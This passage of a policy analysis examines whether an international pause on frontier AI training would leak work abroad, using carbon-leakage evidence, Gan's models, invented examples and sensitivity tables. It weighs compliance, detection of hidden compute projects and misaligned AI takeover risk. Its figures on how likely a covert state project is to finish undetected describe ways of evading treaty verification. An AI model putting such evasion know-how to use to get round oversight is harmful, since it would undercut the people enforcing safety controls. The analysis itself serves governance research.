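Models and studies of past data give different results partly because they measure different things. A model can add up effects across the whole world economy, including those of cheaper fuel. A study of past data usually follows particular firms or goods, so it can't produce an economy-wide rate, and it has to separate the policy's effects from those of recessions and changes in energy prices. Many models assume that capital can't move between countries, which rules out the investment leakage that studies of past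 data find most clearly.

Real carbon pricing schemes have also been less strict than those in many models. The EU gave free permits to the industries most likely to leave, so its record shows how much leakage occurred with that protection. A strict policy without it might cause much more leakage.

### Border charges and climate clubs

A border carbon adjustment charges importers for the carbon that foreign producers emitted, so that moving production abroad no longer avoids the carbon price. Branger and Quirion's *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage* (2014) combines 25 studies and finds that these charges lower the leakage rate by 6 percentage points. They work best when they cover every sector and exporters get a rebate. Chen and colleagues put the effect at about 8 percentage points, less than a third of their average modelled leakage rate. Border charges can't stop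 all leakage, because carbon pricing makes fuel cheaper abroad and foreigners can still burn it to make goods for themselves.

Members of a climate club adopt a common climate policy and impose trade penalties on countries that stay out, which gives those countries a reason to join. The modelling results suggest that a larger club has less leakage. Fuel exporters are especially useful members because they can limit supply when prices fall.

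Similar ideas exist for AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies form a coalition and use "digital border measures" against AI services without a safety certificate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Trager and others under which certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The EU's AI Act already keeps non-compliant systems out of the EU market.

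These measures would make it less profitable to move a laboratory abroad, especially if the coalition included the largest markets. They would do little to deter a government that wanted AI for its armed forces. They would also be harder to enforce than a charge on steel, since anyone can download an open-weight model.

### Who has compared AI with carbon?

The closest published comparison is *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), which coins the term "AI leakage" for the possibility that AI companies will relocate to avoid buying permits for their computing. The paper proposes a permit scheme to reduce energy use and help smaller companies compete. The scheme limits only the computing that serves customers and exempts training, which is the main thing a pause would stop.

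*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also uses the word "leakage", for computation that moves to places with lower taxes on data centres. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable permits for large training runs but doesn't discuss leakage. The German Environment Agency has studied leakage from AI data centres, but it means leakage of carbon dioxide.

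Writers on AI policy more often call the problem regulatory arbitrage. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned that strict rules could backfire if companies moved to countries with looser ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) says OpenAI has made the same argument against regulation. The paper disputes that argument and calls the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI development "largely a myth". Companies have an interest in exaggerating how readily they would leave, so their warnings are weak evidence about the leakage rate.

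### Data centres, staff and money

AI work can move abroad faster than steelmaking. The German Umweltbundesamt's *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?* (2025) distinguishes moving operations in the short term from moving investment in the long term. A company with chips in several countries could move a training run almost immediately. If its chips abroad were already busy, it would have to build new data centres, and evidence from carbon schemes suggests that leakage is most likely to appear in investment.

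Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, so a few hundred emigrants could be a large share of the world's expertise. The small number also makes people with these skills easier for governments to track.

Some countries might compete to attract AI companies. *AI regulation*, a legal study of competition between regulators, describes how companies can share the profits of moving with the country that receives them, which gives that country a reason to keep its rules loose. Users can move as well. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to AI models is likely to send demand to providers outside Western rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) says that a country that loses market share this way also loses some of its ability to oversee AI.

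A pause can't use the main remedy for leakage in carbon markets, which is to give companies free permits. A steelmaker with free permits has a reason to stay because it can keep emitting. Bornstein and Bedi adopt this remedy for AI, but a free permit to train a frontier model would defeat the purpose of a pause. The nearest substitute is to let companies keep selling their existing models, as most pause proposals do. That would keep much of the revenue at home, but a researcher who wants to build a stronger model would still have a reason to leave.

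Leakage can also happen within a country. If a pause restricts only large training runs, developers may put more effort into runs just below the limit. Christoph expects companies to try splitting up their work in response. If one company pauses alone, its domestic rivals can take its customers and staff. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has said a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is".

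Rules may also spread abroad, which is the opposite of leakage. California and the EU have sometimes set rules that companies follow in other countries too, perhaps because making one product for every market is simpler. A safety standard might spread this way, but a ban on developing stronger AI probably wouldn't, because a company outside the ban gains by ignoring it.

### Would outsiders get cheaper chips?

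Signatories to a pause would need fewer new chips for training, so outsiders might be able to buy more at a lower price. This is the equivalent of cheaper fuel in carbon leakage, but governments have a much better chance of preventing it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. The goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. No small group of countries controls the world's coal, but a coalition that included the main chip makers could refuse to sell to outsiders at any price.

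Lower demand might even make chips more expensive, because each new generation needs costly factories, which companies may not build without their largest customers. Coal already in the ground can still be sold cheaply. Existing chips are a greater concern, because a paused company would have a reason to sell or rent out its idle chips unless the agreement forbade it.

Export bans also leak. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares them to sanctions on Russian oil and argues that a ban usually works like a large tax, raising the price for buyers without cutting them off. On this view, supply control would reduce the leakage caused by cheaper chips but wouldn't eliminate it. The post supports this with an analogy and doesn't estimate the effect's size.

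A chip shortage can also encourage outsiders to use their chips more efficiently. Bornstein and Bedi think American export controls pushed Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to do this. If the methods they developed spread, the restrictions could make every remaining chip in the world more useful.

### What happens to published research?

In climate policy, new technology mostly reduces leakage because it is cleaner. Published AI research can reduce leakage or increase it, since safety research makes outsiders' projects less dangerous and capability research speeds them up. A pause that stops new capability research leaves outsiders with less to copy, which matters a great deal if most of a follower's progress comes from diffusion.

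In Gan's model, under the independent rule, if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress while both race, the risk falls only from 99% to 94%. If the leader instead uses 7.7% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety, the risk falls from 90% to 35%. Shared safety research therefore helps much more when the leader slows down enough to do that research.

Since some safety techniques also make models more useful, an agreement that encourages safety publications would need someone to review them first.

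### Why a small leak could matter more

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever someone emits it. AI development isn't like that, or, as Christoph puts it, "Compute is not harm". If work moves to a less careful developer, the danger can increase even though the amount of work falls. When the risks are small enough to add together,

net reduction in risk = reduction inside × (1 − leakage rate × relative danger)

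where relative danger compares a unit of work outside with the same work inside if there had been no pause. With a leakage rate of 27%, the average in the carbon models, a pause keeps 73% of its benefit if outside work is equally dangerous, 46% if it is twice as dangerous, and none if it is about 3.7 times as dangerous.

In Gan's model, the follower learns about safety more slowly than a full-speed leader, so at the same level of capability its systems are about 1.7 times as dangerous as the leader's after a year and 2.2 times after 18 months. At the 18-month ratio, a 27% leakage rate would leave about two-fifths of the pause's benefit.

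A low leakage rate can hide a large remaining danger, because large risks don't add up like emissions. In an invented case, a pause stops ten frontier projects but one starts again abroad, so the leakage rate is 10%. If each project has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, ten projects carry an 89% risk and one carries 20%, so the pause still removes most of the risk. If each has a 90% chance, ten projects make catastrophe almost certain, but one project still carries a 90% risk, so the 10% leak undoes about 90% of the pause's benefit. Even small leaks should therefore worry people who think any superintelligence project would probably end in disaster.

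Leaked work could also be less dangerous than the leakage rate implies. Ten tonnes of carbon do the same harm whether they come from one country or ten, but AI research split among ten weak projects might never produce a dangerous system. An analyst therefore needs to know both how much work moves and whether it creates or strengthens a leading project.

### Leakage rates from Gan's figures

Gan doesn't report leakage rates, but an analyst can calculate them from each country's share of the global risk when the follower races. In a full-speed race, the leader accounts for 67 points and the follower for 13. If the leader adopts a monthly risk ceiling, its share falls to 49 and the follower's rises to 47, so

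leakage rate = (47 − 13) / (67 − 49) = 34/18, or about 190%

The table repeats the calculation for other policies, using Gan's rounded figures and the first-arrival rule.

| Leader's policy | Fall in leader's share | Rise in follower's share | Leakage rate | Rate using cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly risk ceiling | 18 | 34 | 190% | Roughly 660% |
| Research with older models | 16 | 23 | 140% | Roughly 270% |
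| 0.85% of compute to capability research, with extra safety work | 63 | 51 | 81% | About 60% |
| 5% of compute to capability research, with extra safety work | 56 | 18 | 32% | About 13% |
| More safety research at full speed | 26 | 3 | 12% | Zero |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 48 | −3 | −6% | About −9% |

Part of the rise in the follower's chance of causing the first catastrophe is mechanical, because the follower can cause it only if the leader hasn't already done so. A safer leader therefore leaves the world exposed to the follower for longer. The clearest example is the policy of doing more safety research at full speed. Neither country changes its pace and the follower is as dangerous as before, yet the calculation gives 12% leakage.

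The last column avoids this problem by using cumulative hazard, the total H in Gan's model, because hazards from two countries add together, as emissions do. Under the risk ceiling, the leader's own risk falls from 75% to 65%, which lowers its H from 1.39 to 1.05. The global risk rises from 80% to 97%, which implies that the follower's H rises from 0.22 to about 2.46. The follower's increase is more than six times the leader's reduction. The first method understates this ratio because much of the 18-point fall in the leader's share comes from the follower causing a catastrophe before the leader would have.

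Rounding makes the two largest hazard rates imprecise, though both stay well above 100%. The rates for the slowdowns and the pause are also approximate, since Gan doesn't give the leader's separate risk for them. But both methods rank the policies in the same order. Policies that delay the leader at high capability leak more risk than they remove, while an early pause leaks none.

The pause has negative leakage for two reasons. A halted leader gives the follower less to copy. The leader also finishes quickly after restarting, and under the first-arrival rule this ends the follower's danger too.

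These rates measure something narrower than carbon leakage. The follower in Gan's model is already racing, and its computing power doesn't depend on what the leader does. The model leaves out companies moving abroad, researchers emigrating and chips getting cheaper. If a pause also had those effects, the true rates would be higher. For a pause like the one in the last row, some relocation could easily raise the rate from −6% to above zero.

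A low leakage rate doesn't make an outsider safe either. For a rival as large as Gan's follower, what it would do anyway matters more than leakage, especially under the independent rule. Leakage matters most for countries with no frontier project of their own, where a few relocated teams and data centres could create one.

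## How much does the risk reduction change when these assumptions change?

In the invented example used earlier, the risk of catastrophe is 40% with no pause, 15% if the parties keep one and 45% if somebody breaks it. The 45% covers every kind of breach, but a breach that the other side discovers in time should do less harm than one it misses. Suppose the risk is 30% if inspectors catch the breach in time and 50% if they don't, and let d be the probability of timely detection. Then

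risk if broken = d × 30% + (1 − d) × 50%

which is 45% when d is 25%. With c as the probability of compliance, the expected risk is as follows.

| Compliance (c) | d = 0 | d = 0.25 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18.5% | 18% | 17.5% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 21% | 20% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 32.5% | 30% | 27.5% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 39% | 35% | 31% |

At c = 0.8 and d = 0.25, raising compliance by ten points lowers the risk by 3 points, while raising detection by ten points lowers it by only 0.4. Detection has a small effect here because it matters only when somebody cheats, which happens in one case in five. If half of those breaches were open withdrawals, which need no detecting, the same increase in detection would lower the risk by 0.2 points.

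These figures understate the value of inspectors because a government that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. If raising the chance of detection by ten points also raised compliance by five points, the risk would fall by 1.8 points. The effect is much larger in Gan's agreement game because a government cheats when the chance of timely detection is below 32% and can comply when it is above. With the risks in this example, switching from certain cheating to certain compliance at that threshold would cut the risk from about 44% to 15%.

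Good detection can also make a broken pause less risky than no pause. At d = 0.75, a broken pause has a 35% risk, so signing lowers the risk even if somebody is certain to cheat. At d = 0.5, a broken pause and no pause are equally risky. If inspectors never catch anyone in time, the pause lowers the risk only when the probability of compliance is above 29%.

The 30% figure depends on somebody responding effectively once inspectors find a breach. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement, leaves open what that response would be and what would make it a deterrent. If governments argued about the evidence until it was too late, the risk after a detected breach would be close to 50%, and d would have little effect on the risk reduction.

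### Which assumptions move the modelled results?

The largest published change comes from the assumption about when the danger ends. Under the first-arrival rule, where the first country to finish ends all danger, a 24-month mutual pause in Gan's model cuts the risk from 80% to 7%. Under the independent rule, where each programme stays dangerous until it finishes, the same pause cuts the risk from 99% to 79%. The reduction shrinks from 73 percentage points to 20, even though both countries comply perfectly under either rule.

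An analyst who isn't sure which rule is right can average the risk estimates from both. If each rule gets equal weight, the risk is about 90% without the pause and 43% with it. That is a large reduction, but few governments would consider a 43% risk a success.

The choice of rule also changes the value of other terms in the agreement. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research lowers the remaining risk under the first-arrival rule by only 0.7 points after a 36-month pause and by less than 3 points after a 24-month pause. Based on these results, negotiators might well give up this requirement in exchange for something else.

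Under the independent rule, they would give up most of the benefit of the pause. Gan doesn't report this case, but it can be roughly estimated from the model's equations. A 24-month pause leaves about 1.2% of the leader's later danger and 36% of the follower's. If the follower had the leader's knowledge, its remaining danger would be about 30 times smaller, and the 79% risk would fall to roughly 10%. Matched research takes few resources and would greatly reduce the risk if the first-arrival rule is wrong.

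A slower takeoff greatly increases the remaining risk but doesn't always change the reduction much. With a 36-month takeoff, a 36-month pause leaves a risk of 10.3% instead of 2.3%, because the leader takes longer to finish after restarting and the follower spends more time at dangerous levels. But the risk of a race rises too, so the reduction falls only from 78 percentage points to 77. A government could ignore this difference when deciding whether to pause, but would need to account for it when deciding when to restart, because a 24-month pause would leave a risk of 26%.

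The size of the risk reduction depends mostly on how high the risk is without a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about a single AI developer, cites a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. If one of these figures replaced the 75% for a full-speed takeoff, and safety research still removed the same proportion of the danger, the 24-month pause would reduce risk by about 27 points at 25%, 11 points at 10% and between 5 and 6 points at 5%. A second companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), finds that this kind of scaling changes the level of risk but not how policies compare.

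That paper also varies how much protection safety research provides. The usual value is 0.086 units of knowledge a month, and the tests run from 0.060 to 0.117. By the model's formula, the usual value is equivalent to believing that a 12-month stop would leave a risk of about 40%, the lowest about 50%, and the highest about 30%. Across this range, the risk under one policy, which moves computing power from customers to safety research, varies from 43% to 58%.

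The same uncertainty matters more in a long pause because its effect compounds. At 0.060 units a month, a 24-month pause leaves about 4.5% of the leader's later danger instead of 1.2%, so a 30% error in the productivity of safety research makes the remaining danger nearly four times as large. Gan says nobody has measured this productivity in units of risk.

Plan A also holds that how the time is used matters a great deal. One of its authors gives a 95% chance of a "great future" after ten well-managed years under the plan, 50% after ten years of a simple cap on compute with no allowance for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These figures aren't comparable with Gan's, because a great future requires more than avoiding catastrophe. By these estimates, the simple cap adds 30 percentage points over no slowdown, and good management adds another 45.

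### Smooth effects and thresholds

Some assumptions, such as leakage, change the result gradually, so a rough estimate is good enough. If leaked work were as dangerous as the work it replaced, the 27% average rate from the carbon models would take about 7 points off the 25-point reduction in the invented example. The expected risk would rise from 21% to about 26%. At half the leakage rate, the risk would rise by half as much.

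Risk also rises gradually with the covert share at first, and there is no share at which a hidden project suddenly becomes dangerous. Under Gan's square-root rule, a project with twice the chips advances about 1.4 times as fast. The danger depends on whether it finishes before inspectors find it, and the chance of that rises gradually too. Suppose a project needs to make the progress that a full-speed leader would make in 12 months, copies nothing, and faces the detection rate in Gan's main example. It has about a 1% chance of finishing undetected with 0.75% of the leader's compute, and an 11% chance with 3%.

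The risk also changes smoothly with the date of an open collapse, at least under the first-arrival rule. In Gan's model, if both countries abandon a 24-month pause after 12 months, the effect is the same as that of a 12-month pause. The risk is 27% instead of 7%, which is still 53 percentage points lower than with no pause. A secret breach could be much worse, because one country keeps waiting while the other advances.

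Catch-up time, by contrast, has a threshold. In the agreement game, the pause ends if catch-up time falls below about seven months. If both countries then race as though there had been no pause, the risk in the invented example rises from 15% to 40%. Varying catch-up time only between 8 and 12 months would show no effect on compliance, which would be badly misleading if the true value were 6 months.

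Whether a government defects also depends on how much it values winning the race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) studies hardware that would enforce an agreement's rules on AI chips. It assumes at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and sets the value of winning at no more than 1.5. Under those assumptions, a government would need odds of 3 to 1 on winning for defection to make sense. The paper describes its analysis as "quite sensitive" to the value of winning, so a leader who thinks victory is worth far more might defect at much worse odds.

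In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule can both keep monthly danger below the ceiling and limit the delay to 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Even with all of its compute devoted to safety, the developer would need at least 17.2 months to learn enough. It has 30 months, the 18 of a full-speed takeoff plus the 12 of delay, and the 57% threshold is 17.2 divided by 30.

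That 57% is only a minimum, because a developer that put everything into safety would never build the final system. Gan knows that a policy of learning for a year before resuming development works, and this requires 69% of usual productivity. The lowest productivity tested in the second companion paper is 70%, so the promises hold across the whole tested range, but with almost no margin at the low end.

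Gan's results cover only two values of the end rule, and reality could easily fall between them. For example, the winning country might be able to stop its rival's programme only after several months, or might succeed only half the time.

When the location of a threshold is uncertain, expected risk changes gradually instead of jumping at a single point. Similarly, in Roussel and colleagues' model of two states, more uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence blurs the boundary between racing and pausing. Suppose a pause survives only if catch-up time is at least some minimum, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 9 months. Within that range, each month of catch-up time lost makes the pause 25 percentage points less likely to survive. If the risk is 15% when the pause survives and 40% when it doesn't, each lost month adds about 6 percentage points of risk. Analysts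 who don't know exactly where a threshold is should average over its possible values in this way instead of assuming that they are on the safe side of it.

### Why related assumptions should change together

Most sensitivity tests change one input and hold the rest at their usual values. In a supplement to the agreement paper, Gan separately varies the speed of copying, compute growth, monitoring costs, the discount rate and the length of takeoff. Compute growth and monitoring costs have the largest effect on the date when cooperation fails. This method shows which inputs deserve attention, but it can miss a bad outcome that several inputs cause together.

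When enforcement is weak because inspectors lack money or access, a government can hide more chips, and inspectors take longer to find the project that uses them. The table continues the calculation for a hidden project that copies nothing. The table's lower detection rate, 0.008 a month, is the rough rate from the four secret weapons programmes discussed earlier.

| Project's share of the leader's compute | Detection rate of 0.0319 a month | Detection rate of 0.008 a month |
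|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 1% | 33% |
| 3% | 11% | 57% |

Each figure is the chance that the project finishes before anyone finds it. A larger share of compute alone adds 10 percentage points and slower detection alone adds 32, but together they add 56. Testing the two separately and adding the results would miss a quarter of the combined effect.

According to an article in War on the Rocks, solving one verification problem can make another worse. A test that raises d but keeps c at 0.8 assumes that more intrusive inspections won't drive a government out of the agreement.

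The assumed risk without a pause and the probability of compliance both depend on beliefs about how dangerous AI is. A government that thinks AI carries little risk sees less to gain from a pause and has more reason to cheat. Lowering the assumed risk without also lowering the probability of compliance therefore overstates the benefit of a pause.

The productivity of safety research also affects the risk without a pause, because a developer working at full speed learns about safety too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* offers two ways to handle this. One leaves the underlying danger of each system unchanged, so weaker safety research raises the risk at full speed. The other rescales that danger to keep the full-speed risk at 75%.

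With the usual productivity of safety research, a 12-month pause lowers the risk by 35 percentage points. If that productivity is halved, the reduction shrinks by about half or more, depending on whether the underlying danger is held fixed or rescaled. With the danger fixed, Gan's equations give a risk of about 94% at full speed and 81% after the pause, a reduction of 13 points. With the danger rescaled, the risk falls from 75% to 57%, a reduction of 18 points.

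This rescaling changes two inputs together, and Gan refits several others to test a slower takeoff. But no published model of an international pause seems to vary compliance, hidden compute, detection and leakage jointly. The closest method comes from work on AI risk in general. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates replaces the single numbers in a chain of conditional probabilities with probability distributions. Catastrophe requires every step in the chain to happen, so one unlikely step makes the overall risk low.

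A pause succeeds only if several things go right. Suppose it needs compliance, restraint by outsiders, productive safety research and a safe finish, and each has an 80% chance. All four happen only 41% of the time if they are independent, but 80% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Dependence can make a pause more likely to succeed as well as more likely to fail badly, so an analyst has to estimate the dependence instead of just adding a margin for pessimism.

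### Which assumptions matter most?

The table ranks the assumptions roughly by how much they change the result across the range of values in the sources. The rows use different measures because Gan's model doesn't include leakage, hidden projects or a probability of compliance. The effects of leakage, compliance and detection come from the invented example, with c = 0.8 and d = 0.25 except where a row gives a different value.

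Leakage ranks above compliance only because leakage estimates from carbon policy vary so widely. Compliance would rank higher if governments behaved as they do in the agreement game, where they either comply fully or not at all. In the example, the risk is 15% with full compliance and 45% with none. Detection would also rank higher if it deterred cheating, since its row includes only the direct effect.

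| Assumption | Range in the sources | Effect on the result | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without a pause | 5% to 75% for one developer at full speed | A 24-month pause removes between about 5 and 73 points | Weak: surveys and judgements about different outcomes and periods |
| When the danger ends | First-arrival or independent rule | A 24-month pause removes 73 or 20 points | None: a modelling choice |
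| Follower's safety research | Half the leader's usual rate, or matched to the leader's | Less than 3 points under the first-arrival rule, about 70 under the independent rule | None for the follower's rate, though a treaty could set it |
| Leakage | −8% to 90% | Expected risk between 19% and 39% | Weak: carbon models, with no estimate for AI |
| Productivity of safety research | 0.060 to 0.117 units a month | Risk between 43% and 58% under one policy | Weak: fitted to a judgement |
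| Length of takeoff | 18 to 36 months in Gan's runs | A 24-month pause removes 73 or 61 points | Weak: forecasts with very wide ranges |
| Compliance for the whole term | About 40% over ten years to 72% over five | Expected risk between 33% and 23% | Weak: judgements by Plan A's authors |
| Covert share | 0.1% to 3% of the world's compute | Chance of finishing undetected between nearly zero and 11%, or up to 57% with slow detection | Moderate for smuggling, weak for a state project under a treaty |
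| Timely detection | 9% to 50% within 12 months | Expected risk falls by 1.6 points | Weak: four old cases and expert judgement |
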